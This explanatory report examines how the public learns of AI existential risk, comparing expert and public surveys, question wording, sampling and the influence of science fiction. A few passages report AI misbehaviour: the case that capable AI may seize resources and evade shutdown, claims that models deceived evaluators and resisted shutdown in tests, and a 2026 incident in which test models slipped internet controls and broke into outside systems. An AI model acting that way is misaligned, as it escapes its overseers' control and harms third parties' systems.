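# How non-specialists come to hear of AI existential risk, and how first encounters shape what they think

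## The claim that AI could end humanity, and what it means to have a view on it

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that advanced AI could cause human extinction, or a permanent and severe loss of humanity's power over its future. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, traces the modern warning to a 1983 essay by the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge. Vinge drew on I. J. Good's 1965 argument that a machine that outthinks people could design its own successors, and so would be the last invention people need to make. For decades the idea was discussed mostly in science fiction and by a small circle of researchers. In May 2023, hundreds of AI researchers and executives, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, signed a one-sentence statement that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside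 pandemics and nuclear war. Most people have come across the claim in a film, a headline, a video or a conversation rather than through technical work.

### The argument

The case starts from the expectation that AI will become more capable than people. Superintelligence is the usual word for AI that is far more capable than the best humans at nearly every mental task. Those who expect it soon often argue that once AI systems can do AI research, each generation can help to build a better one, and progress may speed up. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of leading AI companies warned of a real risk that capabilities will accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. The mathematician Klainerman doubts this mechanism, arguing that existing self-improving systems work within frameworks that people designed, and that nobody has explained how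 optimisation towards a set objective would produce a new conceptual framework such as calculus or quantum mechanics. This is an argument against a runaway process with no people in it, but a weaker one against AI overtaking people more slowly. Klainerman does expect machines to go on overtaking people at tasks that once counted as measures of intelligence.

If AI does get ahead, its goals may not be the ones its makers intended. (A "goal" here is an outcome the system reliably steers towards, and implies no wishes or feelings.) Developers train a modern system by adjusting it until its outputs score well on some measure, rather than writing out its behaviour line by line. A system that learns to please the people who grade its answers may tell them what they like to hear, which is only sometimes true. Hall (2026), in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*, describes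 alignment as the difficult problem of matching a model's behaviour and apparent objectives to what humans want. AIPI's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026), from an advocacy group that polls American voters, sets out the dispute over regulation: proponents say that models have already deceived evaluators and resisted shutdown in controlled tests, while opponents say that premature rules would give up economic gains and lose ground to China. The opponents' argument is about what governments should do and does not address whether the goals are safe.

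A capable system with the wrong goal might also gather resources and evade control, even if nobody built it to be hostile. More money, computing power and access would generally help it reach whatever outcome it steers towards, and being switched off would stop it. Both sides can cite events from 2026. Hall reports that in July, OpenAI models undergoing a cybersecurity test got round the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, an AI start-up. Anthropic disclosed similar break-ins by its own models, which it first blamed on faulty test set-ups and later also on the models' biased reasoning and recklessness. Artem Dinaburg of the security company Trail of Bits told Hall that the incidents so far have generally been security incidents, and that better security practice may be the more attainable place to start. The break-ins show that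 systems can get past controls while carrying out a task, which is well short of accumulating power over months for ends of their own.

The risk is existential because nobody could undo the loss. Engineers can study an air crash and build the next aircraft differently, but extinction would leave nobody to try again, and people who had lost control to a more capable system might be unable to regain it. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, quotes the AI researcher Paul Christiano on a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term."

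Because each of the four steps depends on those before it, a person can multiply their probabilities to get an overall estimate. Someone who gives the steps 90%, 50%, 40% and 30% arrives at about 5%, while someone who gives them 95%, 80%, 80% and 80% arrives at about 49%. These numbers are invented, but they show how moderate disagreements at each step can produce very different totals. The calculation also leaves out other routes to the same end, such as a gradual handover of decisions to machines, so the result may be too low.

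### What AI researchers think

Individual researchers' estimates of the probability of "doom" range from near zero to the 99.9% that *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Some of these researchers are answering different questions, since "doom" may mean extinction, lasting disempowerment or any existential catastrophe.

The survey figure that people quote most often dates from 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey conducted that year of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. One question asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the species. Among the 1,321 people who received a usable version of the question, the median answer was 5%, but a minority of much higher answers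 pulled the mean up to 16.2%. Kestin and Soares (2026) later used these figures as a benchmark in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. Most respondents, 68%, still thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones.

A team at University College London (UCL) instead included an open question in its summer 2024 survey of AI researchers: what one thing most worries you about AI? The team first published the survey as *Visions, values, voices* (2025). For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) sorted 3,718 answers by hand. Existential risk accounted for 3.4%, behind malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%). Another 4.0% fell into a separate category for alignment and control. Partly for that reason, Karanam, who did most of the sorting, cautions in *Are AI researchers concerned about the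 existential threat of AI?* that the figure for existential risk does not tell the full story.

The 3.4% and 16.2% figures can both be right, because the UCL question measures which risk worries researchers most and the 2023 question measures how likely they think extinction is. A researcher could, for example, give extinction a 5% chance and still worry most about misinformation.

Each survey has critics. O'Donovan and colleagues object that the 2023 survey treated researchers as forecasters with privileged knowledge and obscured their uncertainty by reporting a number. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, AI ethics researcher Margaret Mitchell notes that the organisers left out AI ethics conferences, and suspects that people who want to be heard are more likely to reply. The survey's leader responds in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that people underrate its method because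 of misunderstandings. The same concern about who replies applies to the UCL survey, whose team invited 99,516 authors and analysed 4,260 responses.

Opinion may also have changed. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a newer survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. But a person could support that policy because of concerns about jobs or fraud rather than extinction. Familiarity with safety research seems to matter too. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), the experts who knew least about it were also the least concerned about catastrophe. A survey taken at one time cannot show whether knowledge produces concern or concern leads people to read the research.

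### The parts of a view

To have a view on the claim, a person must first have heard it. Surveys can simply ask people whether they have, or they can apply a stricter test by asking what might cause human extinction and counting those who name AI without having seen it as an option. The stricter test measures unprompted awareness. Believing the claim means giving it some probability, known in the field's slang as p(doom). Concern is how worried people say they are when asked about the risk directly. As with experts, it need not match the probability they give, so someone who says 10% may worry less than someone who says 1%. Salience is how much weight the issue has with a person compared with other issues, for instance when voting. People may also act on their view by voting on the issue, giving money, writing to a representative or changing jobs.

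In an invented example, a dispatcher at a haulage firm reads in September 2026 that Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, puts the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%. She is inclined to believe the claim because Hubinger works with these systems and has no obvious reason to speak badly of them. When a pollster rings that evening, she says extinction is "somewhat likely" and that she is "somewhat worried". She means it, and has her grandchildren in mind. Asked what will decide her vote, she names food prices, her son's rent, and the self-driving lorries that may put her firm's drivers out of work. The next morning she uses a chatbot to draft a letter to the landlord.

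SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) describes much the same sequence and asks how such a belief affects the people who hold it. Perhaps it doesn't affect them very much, and the dispatcher need not be confused. Losing work seems more likely to her, and closer. She may also see nothing useful to do. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all*, complained that the most widely read warning of that month left out what people are supposed to do about it. According to *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), some AI researchers also seem to live as before, even though they say when asked that AI will surely surpass people at every cognitive task soon enough.

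Surveys often show what concerns people but not how they rank those concerns, because they let people call everything important. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports a poll in which about eight in ten Americans said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. Only a question that made them choose would show which matters more to them. Ortutay and Sanders also interviewed a truck driver in Minnesota who named job loss as his top concern without being asked to choose.

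### Why the same person gives different answers

Even a well-designed survey question may draw answers from people who barely have an opinion. The classic evidence is in the political scientist Philip Converse's "The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics" (1964), which used interviews that asked the same Americans the same questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. Many people changed sides between interviews, and many changed back, while overall public opinion hardly moved. Answers four years apart also matched about as well as answers two years apart, though they should have matched less well if people had been slowly changing their minds. On one question, whether government should leave electric power and housing to private business, the pattern fitted a model in which a small group held a firm opinion throughout and everyone else answered as if tossing a coin. Converse called such answers "non-attitudes",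 meaning that people with no opinion supply one because an interviewer has asked.

Others thought this too harsh. Christopher Achen argued in 1975 that vague questions would produce the same instability even among people with real opinions. John Zaller proposed in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992) that people hold a mix of considerations, many of them conflicting, rather than a fixed opinion or none at all. A consideration is any reason or image that might tip them one way or the other. In his account, people answer a question from whichever considerations come to mind, and that depends on the morning's news, a recent conversation or the previous question.

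Say the dispatcher holds ten considerations about AI and extinction, six that incline her to worry (Hubinger's warning, a film, her unease about chatbots) and four that do not (a chatbot's silly mistake, earlier scares that came to nothing). Whenever someone asks, three of the ten come to mind at random and she goes with the majority. In 80 of the 120 possible sets of three, most of the considerations incline her to worry, so she says "worried" two times in three. The chance that she gives different answers on two separate days is 2 × 2/3 × 1/3, or about 44%, even though she has learned nothing in between and has not changed her mind. If the questionnaire opens with a line about Hubinger, so that his warning is always one of her three, the chance of a worried answer rises to five in six.

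Random variation in people's answers mostly cancels out across a large sample, but the effects of question wording, question order or that week's news don't, because they influence all respondents at once. Hendrix (2026), in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*, found that the American majority for "too fast" or "slow down" ranged from 55% to 77% across five polls in one year, each with its own wording. The Americans in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also held conflicting considerations. They were hopeful about scientific advances, worried about jobs, and wanted to slow AI without stopping it.

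### How studies look for a change of mind

The simplest way to study how a film or an article affects people is a before-and-after study. Researchers ask a group some questions, show them a message, then ask the same questions again and compare each person's two answers. This is cheap and shows whose answers changed and in which direction. But the message may not be the only cause of the change. Over weeks, the news may have changed too. That is less of a problem over a single evening, but people remember their first answers and can guess what the speaker hopes to hear. A change that comes from such guessing is called a demand effect. People who dislike the message may also leave before the second round. Without a comparison group that answers twice without seeing the message, researchers cannot tell how much of the change the message caused.

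A randomised experiment supplies a comparison group. Researchers assign people by chance to receive the message, a different message or none, and compare the groups afterwards. Chance spreads prior knowledge, politics and temperament roughly evenly, and the week's news reaches all the groups alike, so researchers can attribute a difference in answers to the messages, within a calculable margin of error. If 62% of 500 readers of an article on extinction say they are worried, against 54% of 500 readers of an article on gardening, the estimated effect is 8 percentage points, give or take about 6. Randomisation does not remove demand effects, since readers of the extinction article can still guess its purpose. It also does not show whether the article gave readers a new belief or just reminded them of an old consideration. To find that out, researchers have to ask them again weeks later.

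Neither design easily captures a person's first encounter with the claim that AI could end humanity. That encounter usually comes unexpectedly, often in childhood through a film. Researchers cannot easily screen for people who have yet to hear the claim, because asking "Have you heard that AI could cause human extinction?" tells them the claim. Researchers can ask people to recall the occasion years later, but everything they have heard since may have coloured the memory. People who have not heard the claim are also scarce. Of the 89 people whom Kestin and Soares surveyed before and after a public talk, one reported having heard nothing about the arguments. Those who remain probably follow the news less than most, so their reactions may be a poor guide to how everyone else first reacted. Most studies therefore measure the effect of one more exposure on people who already have some ideas about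 AI, whether from a headline or a film.

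## How surveys measure awareness and concern

Pollsters use five main types of question to measure what people think about the claim that AI could end humanity. They ask people to name possible causes of human extinction without prompting, choose causes from a list, say how concerned they are, describe in words how likely the outcome is, or estimate that likelihood as a percentage. In 2026, the headline figures for Americans ranged from 27% to 73%, and much of that variation comes from differences in the questions asked.

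### Naming causes without help

The Existential Risk Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* reports the longest American series of surveys on unprompted awareness. The Observatory, which hopes that wider awareness will lead to regulation, asks people to list three events, the most probable first, that they believe "could potentially cause human extinction within the next 100 years". For each survey, it recruits about 300 adult US residents who are fluent in English through Prolific, an online panel of paid participants. People count as aware if they list AI, "robots" or "computers" anywhere in their three, but "technology" does not count.

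By this measure, 7% were aware in December 2022, 12% in April 2023, 15% in April 2024, 24% in December 2025 and 34% in about August 2026. The post's author doesn't think the 34% means much by itself, since some participants don't take the questions seriously and some contradict themselves. The upward trend is more trustworthy, because careless participants probably distorted early and late readings in much the same way.

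With 300 people, chance alone can shift a result by up to about 5 points either way, so the 3-point rise between April 2023 and April 2024 may be due to chance. The 10-point rise during 2026 is probably real. The author suggests more tentatively that awareness is also rising faster than before. The measured pace went from about half a point a month to about one and a quarter, but with samples this small, the margin of error on that change is larger than the change itself.

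A person who knows the claim well can also count as unaware if they think of three more likely catastrophes. When readers raised this about the 24% figure, the Existential Risk Observatory agreed but doubted that it mattered much, saying that few people have three other serious worries about extinction. A British survey suggests that many do. In the summer of 2024 Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that advises funders, asked 1,452 adults in Great Britain to list three things "most likely to lead to the extinction of humanity" in the next 100 years. It estimated that 58% of British adults would name climate change, 42% nuclear or other weapons of mass destruction, 37% a pandemic, 25% an asteroid or other cosmic event, and only 9% AI. With so many other familiar threats to name, many people could easily have placed AI fourth.

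The open-ended question measures how many people name AI among the first dangers they think of, and the number who have heard of AI existential risk must be higher. The answers don't show what people have in mind, since someone who writes "robots" may be thinking of a film or of a researcher's warning.

### Choosing from a list

In August 2025 the polling company YouGov gave 1,128 US adult citizens a list of eleven threats and let them pick up to three as "the most likely to cause human extinction" (YouGov 2025). "Robots / artificial intelligence" was chosen by 16%, compared with 55% for nuclear war and 34% for climate change. Three percent chose a zombie apocalypse, which gives a rough idea of how many people answer such questions in jest or at random.

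A list shows people answers they might not have thought of. Rethink Priorities compared its British results with a 2023 YouGov poll that listed AI as an option. About 17% of the British public chose AI from the list, nearly twice the 9% who named it unprompted. Climate change fell from 58% unprompted to 38% on the list, partly because most people seem to have chosen only two of YouGov's options but filled in all three blanks in the unprompted question. AI's share rose even though people seem to have made fewer choices from the list.

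Rethink Priorities offers two possible reasons. People may never have considered that AI could cause extinction but find it plausible once they see it listed, or they may have already considered it but kept quiet for fear of looking silly until seeing it on a pollster's list made it respectable. If the first explanation is right, some people come to hold the belief only because they saw the list, whereas if the second is right, the open question misses people who already held it. The two surveys were a year apart and cannot show which explanation is correct.

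In the United States the comparison is reversed. In YouGov's poll, 16% of respondents picked AI from a list, and four months later 24% of the Observatory's respondents named it without one. Prompting can't explain this gap, because a list should raise the figure. Awareness may have grown a little in those months, but the likelier reason is that the two organisations surveyed different sorts of people. This 8-point gap is a reason not to compare the levels of any two polls with different panels.

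Results also depend on how many causes of extinction respondents may choose. In April 2023, Rethink Priorities asked 2,444 US adults from Prolific to choose only the most likely cause, so the poll couldn't show how many would have ranked AI second. It estimated that 42% of the public would choose nuclear war and 4% would choose AI, the lowest share for any of the five specific threats listed.

### Saying how concerned one is

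Surveys get the highest figures when they ask about concern directly. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) quotes the question Quinnipiac University asked that September: "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University, 2026) reports that 38% of US adults were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned, a total of 73%. Another 25% were not so concerned or not concerned at all.

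Roser takes this to mean that 73% of Americans believe there is a risk. That is a reasonable inference about most of them, but "could potentially threaten" sets a low bar, and a person can clear it while thinking the danger remote. The word "concerned" is ambiguous too. Rethink Priorities made this point about a similar YouGov question, saying that people might be reporting how probable they think the outcome is, how bad it would be, how anxious they feel about it, or some mixture. YouGov had asked 20,810 US adults in April 2023 how concerned they were, if at all, that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth". It found 19% very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned. (YouGov has repeated the question since, and in 2026 liberals worried more than conservatives, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*.)

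Rethink Priorities tried to separate these meanings in its own poll that month. It asked people how much they worried, in their daily lives, about the negative effects of AI on themselves and on society. An estimated 72% worried only a little or not at all, and fewer than 10% worried a lot. People reported far less worry in this poll than concern about extinction in YouGov's, even though this question covered every harm from AI, including lost jobs. Most people who told YouGov they were concerned probably meant it but seldom thought about the subject. Rethink Priorities did not ask how much people worried about anything else, so its poll can't show whether 72% is unusual.

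People can also report less concern about a broad category than about something within it. In another survey, YouGov asked about the possibility that "a technology" would end the human race, and 41% were concerned. Since AI is a technology, this figure should be at least as high as the 46% for AI. The surveys were taken at different times, which may account for part of the gap, but a named danger is also easier to picture than an unnamed one.

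Some of Quinnipiac's 73% may have been thinking of people misusing AI rather than AI acting on its own. When the pollsters asked respondents to choose, 52% said they were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% about autonomous AI agents doing so. A terrorist with an AI-designed virus, for example, could threaten human survival even if the AI stayed under human control.

### Saying how likely it is

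Questions about likelihood come closer to what people believe, but the result depends on which answers the pollster counts together. The research company Public First surveyed 2,064 US adults online for Politico on 13–15 September 2026 about the risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17% called it "almost certain", 20% significant and 26% moderate. This means 63% saw at least a moderate risk, but the figure falls to 37% without the "moderate" group. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, adds that 22% saw a very small risk or none, which leaves about 15% who gave none of these answers.

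Two other recent surveys asked whether the outcome was likely. Yahoo/YouGov surveyed 1,770 US adults in October 2025, and Android Central reported the results for a series of statements about AI's future. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters that the magazine The Argument took in late May and early June. The table lists these alongside the 2023 polls.

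| Survey | Time limit | Answers counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rethink Priorities, April 2023 | 10 years | extinction at least moderately likely | 9% |
| Rethink Priorities, April 2023 | 50 years | extinction at least moderately likely | 22% |
| YouGov, 2023, cited by Rethink Priorities | none | extinction very or somewhat likely | 44% |
| Yahoo/YouGov, October 2025 | none stated | "AI will destroy humanity" very or somewhat likely | 53% |
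| The Argument, May–June 2026, reported by Jain | none stated | extinction likely | 27% |
| Politico, September 2026, reported by The Express Tribune | none stated | at least a moderate risk | 63% |

Only the first two rows are directly comparable, because the same people answered both questions. Extending the limit from 10 years to 50 more than doubled the share. Removing the limit probably raises it further, since people can then include the very distant future, but YouGov's 44% also came from a different panel and different answer options. The lower figure in The Argument's poll is harder to explain. That poll surveyed registered voters rather than all adults, and some people may take "destroy humanity" to mean something short of extinction, such as the ruin of civilisation.

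To check whether some respondents were hiding their belief, Rethink Priorities also asked them to guess what share of Americans thought extinction from AI within 10 years was at least moderately likely. The theory was that people who won't admit to an embarrassing opinion will still attribute it to others. The average guess was 18% and the median 13%, compared with the 9% who said they thought so themselves. The gap may reflect some self-censorship, but respondents may equally have overestimated how worried other people were.

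It is doubtful how much thought people put into percentage estimates of the risk, though these seem less vague than words like "moderately". In an earlier American survey by Rethink Priorities, the most common answer for the chance that AI would cause human extinction before 2100 was about 1%, and the median was about 15%. That median was three times the 5% median in the 2023 survey of AI researchers, though the questions differed. The Existential Risk Observatory once asked for percentages as well, and found that many people would "just give a number", sometimes a high one, even if they did not see AI as an existential risk at all. How people enter the number, with a slider or by clicking a button, can also change it.

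Someone who would say 15% if asked for a number could reasonably choose "slightly likely" in one pollster's survey, "somewhat likely" in another's and "a moderate risk" in a third's. Only the first answer would leave them out of the headline figure.

### How 34%, 63% and 73% can all be true

Within about two months in 2026, one survey found that 34% of Americans named AI as a possible cause of extinction, another that 63% saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity, and another that 73% were concerned about the threat to human survival. Imagine 100 Americans who answer all three questions:

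- 34 of them list AI among their three causes of extinction. They also see at least a moderate risk, and they are concerned.
- 29 list nuclear war, climate change and a pandemic. When a pollster brings up AI, they say the risk is moderate or higher and that they are concerned.
- 10 think the risk is very small, or can't say how large it is. They are somewhat concerned anyway, because of what would be at stake.
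- 27 are not concerned, or have no opinion.

The same answers give 34% if only the first group is counted, 63% if the first two are counted, and 73% if the first three are counted.

The three surveys reached different people, so nobody knows how far the groups overlap, and someone who lists AI third may consider all three causes unlikely. There was also a lot of news between the first survey and the others. Landymore recounts that an Anthropic researcher resigned that September, warning that the company was "gambling with our lives", and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for American AI companies to slow down together. Some Public First and Quinnipiac respondents may therefore have been more worried than they would have been in August. But even without that news, the easier questions should have produced the higher numbers, so the three figures don't show how quickly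 concern was growing.

### Agreement bias

Some people tend to agree with statements regardless of their content, out of politeness, haste or indifference. This tendency, called agreement bias, raises the figures when pollsters read out claims and ask whether each is true or likely. In the results Android Central reported, most Americans said yes to four claims about AI: that it will perform any intellectual task a human can (64%), become too advanced for humans to control (63%), help to solve problems such as cancer and climate change (60%), and destroy humanity (53%). Since the last two figures add up to 113%, at least 13% of respondents must have said yes to both. They may have believed both, since a technology could help solve such problems and later destroy humanity, but people who agree with most statements would give the same answers.

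Suppose that 15 people in every 100 call any statement likely, and that 45% of the other 85, or 38 people, really think AI is likely to destroy humanity. The pollster records 15 + 38, or 53%. If the statement had been that humanity will survive AI, the pollster would have recorded the same 15 plus the remaining 47, or 62%. The two results add up to 115%, and the extra 15 points come from the people who would call both statements likely. Researchers can therefore measure agreement bias by giving a statement to a randomly chosen half of a sample and its opposite to the other half.

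Asking people to choose between two statements, as Quinnipiac does in its question about humans and autonomous agents, avoids steering them toward one answer. Its question about concern is more likely to steer them, because "how concerned are you" implies that some concern is normal. YouGov adds "if at all", which makes it easier for people to say they are not concerned.

### Who answers, and how much each answer counts

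Prolific and YouGov use opt-in panels, pools of people who have signed up to take surveys. Panelists may be younger than the general public or more comfortable online, so pollsters weight their answers, counting some more than others to make the sample resemble the population.

Suppose half of all adults are under 45, but a sample of 300 has 200 people under 45 and only 100 who are older. In the sample, 80 of the younger people and 20 of the older people name AI as a cause of extinction. Without weighting, that is 100 out of 300, or 33%. To match the adult population, the pollster counts each younger person as 0.75 of a person and each older one as 1.5, so that each group counts as 150 people. Those who named AI now count as 60 younger people and 30 older people, which is 90 out of 300, or 30%.

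This corrects for age but not for anything the pollster has left out of the weighting. Older people who join online panels may follow technology more closely than others their age, and so may name AI more often. If only 10% of all older adults would name it, rather than the 20% in the sample, the true figure for the population would be 25%, and weighting by age would not reveal it.

Weighting also makes the results less precise. In the YouGov poll with the list of threats, the weights ran from 0.052 to 5.115, so one person's answer counted almost a hundred times as much as another's. As a result, the 1,128 respondents gave about as much information as 650 equally weighted ones would have. The margin of error grew from about 2.9 points to the 3.8 that YouGov reports.

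Rethink Priorities used a more elaborate method for its American poll. It estimated how answers varied with age, sex, race, income, education, party and place, then predicted the answer for each combination of these traits and combined the predictions, weighting each by how common that combination is among US adults. It also checked whether an overly online sample had exaggerated concern. Infrequent internet users were, if anything, more concerned about AI than frequent ones, though the check could not cover the about 7% of American adults who never go online.

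The alternative is a probability sample, in which pollsters select people at random and every adult has a known chance of being chosen. Roser considers only such samples reliable enough to use, and points to an opt-in poll in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth. When the Pew Research Center put the same question to a panel it had recruited at random, 3% agreed. If opt-in panels can exaggerate a rare opinion that much, they might also exaggerate the share of people who are "almost certain" that AI could destroy humanity.

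Few studies of public opinion on AI use good samples. Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025), in *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, examined a database of studies from 2014 to 2023. Of the 112 studies whose sampling they could classify, 18% used probability samples, 39% adjusted an online sample in some way, and 43% used an online sample with no quotas or adjustments. The studies asked mainly about what people thought. Only 4% of the questions concerned feelings and 7% behaviour, which is one reason much more is known about whether people call AI dangerous than about whether it troubles them or changes what they do.

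### Attitudes to AI in general, at home and abroad

Roser compared five American surveys from 2026 that asked about AI as a whole, run by Pew, Gallup, Quinnipiac, the Annenberg Public Policy Center and Ipsos with probability samples of 1,320 to 3,488 adults. Despite their different wording, all five found more people negative about AI than positive, though by very different margins. In Pew's survey, 52% were more concerned than excited, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% chose the option in between. Quinnipiac asked in March whether AI would do more harm or more good in people's daily lives, and 55% said harm and 34% said good. The positive share was much larger than in Pew's survey, mainly, it seems, because Quinnipiac offered no middle answer for people with mixed feelings.

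In early 2023, polls even gave opposite results on whether more Americans expected AI to do mostly good or mostly harm. Rethink Priorities estimated that 48% expected more good than harm and 31% the reverse. Two months earlier, Monmouth University found that only 9% expected more good, 41% more harm and 46% equal amounts of each. Monmouth described AI as "computers that can think for themselves", which may have made respondents think of hostile machines. Its poll was also smaller, with 805 people.

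Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI* draws on a 2026 survey in 32 countries. Americans were more pessimistic than people in most of the other countries about AI's effect on disinformation and jobs, and were the most likely to expect it to damage their country's economy. People in Canada, Australia and Great Britain were also more nervous and less excited than most. Gallup, however, found more positive than negative feelings about AI in 34 of 37 countries, as Chalfant (2026) reports in *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*. Dreksler and colleagues describe people in China and India as often more optimistic than people in the United States and Britain, and advise against applying Western findings elsewhere.

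None of these international results is about extinction. People in a country could be hopeful about AI's effect on their economy and still give disaster a high probability, as many individuals do. The few comparisons about extinction cover only rich Western countries and show small differences. In the Observatory's early surveys, which Rethink Priorities cites, 7% of Americans and 11% of Dutch people named AI unprompted. When YouGov included AI in a list, 17% of Britons chose it in 2023 and 16% of Americans in 2025.

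## Science fiction as the first source of the idea

Popular films have shown machines turning on people since at least 1968, when the computer HAL 9000 killed most of a spaceship's crew in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Someone who saw *The Terminator* at twelve may have pictured dangerous AI that way for decades before hearing anyone argue that the danger is real.

Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022), in *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, asked 1,936 US adults in March 2020 for the first thing that came to mind when they thought about AI. About 11% named something from science fiction, most often *The Terminator* or Skynet, the defence computer that tries to wipe out humanity in that series. Another 48% gave general answers such as "robots" or "computers", and some of those who said "robots" may have had film robots in mind. The first thing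 that comes to mind may not be the first thing a person heard about AI. However, one participant in a focus group on AI in medicine, quoted in *Centering Public Perceptions on Translating AI Into Clinical Practice*, recalled having "probably picked it up first from movies like Arnold Schwarzenegger".

The image also reaches people who avoid the genre. For *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) interviewed 60 students of non-technical subjects in Budapest between 2021 and 2025. Only 15 liked science fiction, yet when asked to imagine a very bad future with AI, many thought first of *The Terminator*. About a third used a well-known title as shorthand, including one whose whole answer was "Like the Matrix!" Vicsek and Pinter point out that memes, stock photos and everyday conversation carry these images to people who have never seen the films.

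### Cultivation theory and how to test it

Cultivation theory holds that long exposure to a medium shapes what people think is normal or likely. The communication researcher George Gerbner developed it from the late 1960s. In his best-known example, crime, American television showed far more violence than most viewers would ever encounter, and heavy viewers tended to overestimate their own chances of encountering it. Researchers now separate effects on such estimates (first-order effects) from effects on general attitudes, such as distrust of strangers (second-order effects). *Media cultivation of public outlooks on artificial general intelligence* (Lim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) applies both ideas to AI that could match people across most intellectual tasks. Here, a first-order effect would be a higher estimate of the chance that machines take over, and a second-order effect would be a dislike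 of AI in general.

A proper test would first check whether most of the science fiction films people watch are frightening, because the theory predicts fear only if they are. Osawa, Miyamoto and colleagues (2022), in *Visions of Artificial Intelligence and Robots in Science Fiction*, classified 115 fictional AI systems, but they chose them partly for their diversity, so the collection can't show what a typical viewer sees. Researchers would then ask people how much science fiction they watch and how likely they think an AI takeover is, compare heavy viewers with light ones, and repeat the questions months later.

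People who like science fiction differ from others to begin with, which makes it hard to tell whether films shape their beliefs about AI. The genre's readers in the 1950s and 1960s were mostly young men, according to The Conversation's *Science fiction helps us deal with science fact*, although its appeal is broader now. Fans may also be keener on technology. Suppose that 40% of technology enthusiasts and 20% of everyone else believe AI could take over, whatever they watch. If enthusiasts make up 60% of heavy viewers and 20% of light viewers, then 32% of heavy viewers will hold the belief, compared with 24% of light viewers, even though the films changed nobody's mind. Researchers can adjust for age, sex and education, but can adjust for enthusiasm only if they asked about it.

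Comparing heavy and light viewers of science fiction could also understate the influence of films. If nearly everyone has absorbed the *Terminator* image, including people who never watch science fiction, then light viewers are a poor comparison group.

### What the studies found

The main studies all predate ChatGPT, which appeared in November 2022, so most of their participants had never talked to a capable AI system. In a 2018 study described in Good Authority, the political scientists Charli Carpenter and Kevin Young examined whether films explained Americans' opposition to autonomous weapons, which campaigners call "killer robots". They asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans which of a list of popular films and series they had seen. Half were asked before the questions about weapons, to remind them of the films, and half afterwards. The reminder made no difference overall,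 and neither did calling the weapons "killer robots". People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons, but the reminder strengthened opposition only among the most devoted fans.

The experiment randomly assigned the reminder but not people's past viewing, so the link between viewing and opposition may reflect the kind of person who becomes a fan. The reminder gives better evidence, but it tests whether thinking of films for a minute changes an answer, while cultivation theory is about decades of watching. Opposing a weapon is also very different from believing that AI could end humanity.

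In *Scary Robots* (2019), Cave, Coughlan and Dihal asked about an idea closer to existential risk. They showed a panel of 1,078 UK adults eight hopes and fears about AI, including one they labelled "uprising", which was worded for participants as "AI might enable computers to become more powerful than us." About 44% had come across this idea in the media or in conversation, 45% were concerned about it and 7% were excited. On a ten-point scale of likelihood, 30% chose one of the top three scores and 16% one of the bottom three. The statement doesn't mention anyone dying, so these figures don't measure belief in extinction.

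The survey is weaker evidence about where the idea came from. When participants described AI in their own words, a quarter of the 622 who answered mentioned robots, but only 14 mentioned fiction, too few for the researchers to draw any conclusion about its influence. More men (48%) than women (39%) knew the uprising idea, and Cave and colleagues suggest this may be because science fiction was aimed at teenage boys for most of its history. They were more surprised that people with less money and education knew it less often, since British tabloids often illustrate AI stories with the Terminator.

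For *Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media*, Nader, Toprac and colleagues (2022) surveyed 1,222 people in the United States in spring 2020, with quotas for age, education and gender, and asked directly about films. From a list of things AI can do, 228 people (19%) ticked "take over the world", compared with 624 (51%) who ticked "replace human jobs". People who said they got information about AI from entertainment were no more likely than others to believe in a takeover. This may be because fiction shows both helpful and dangerous AI. When asked what images came to mind, 647 people chose helpful robots and 527 chose killer robots.

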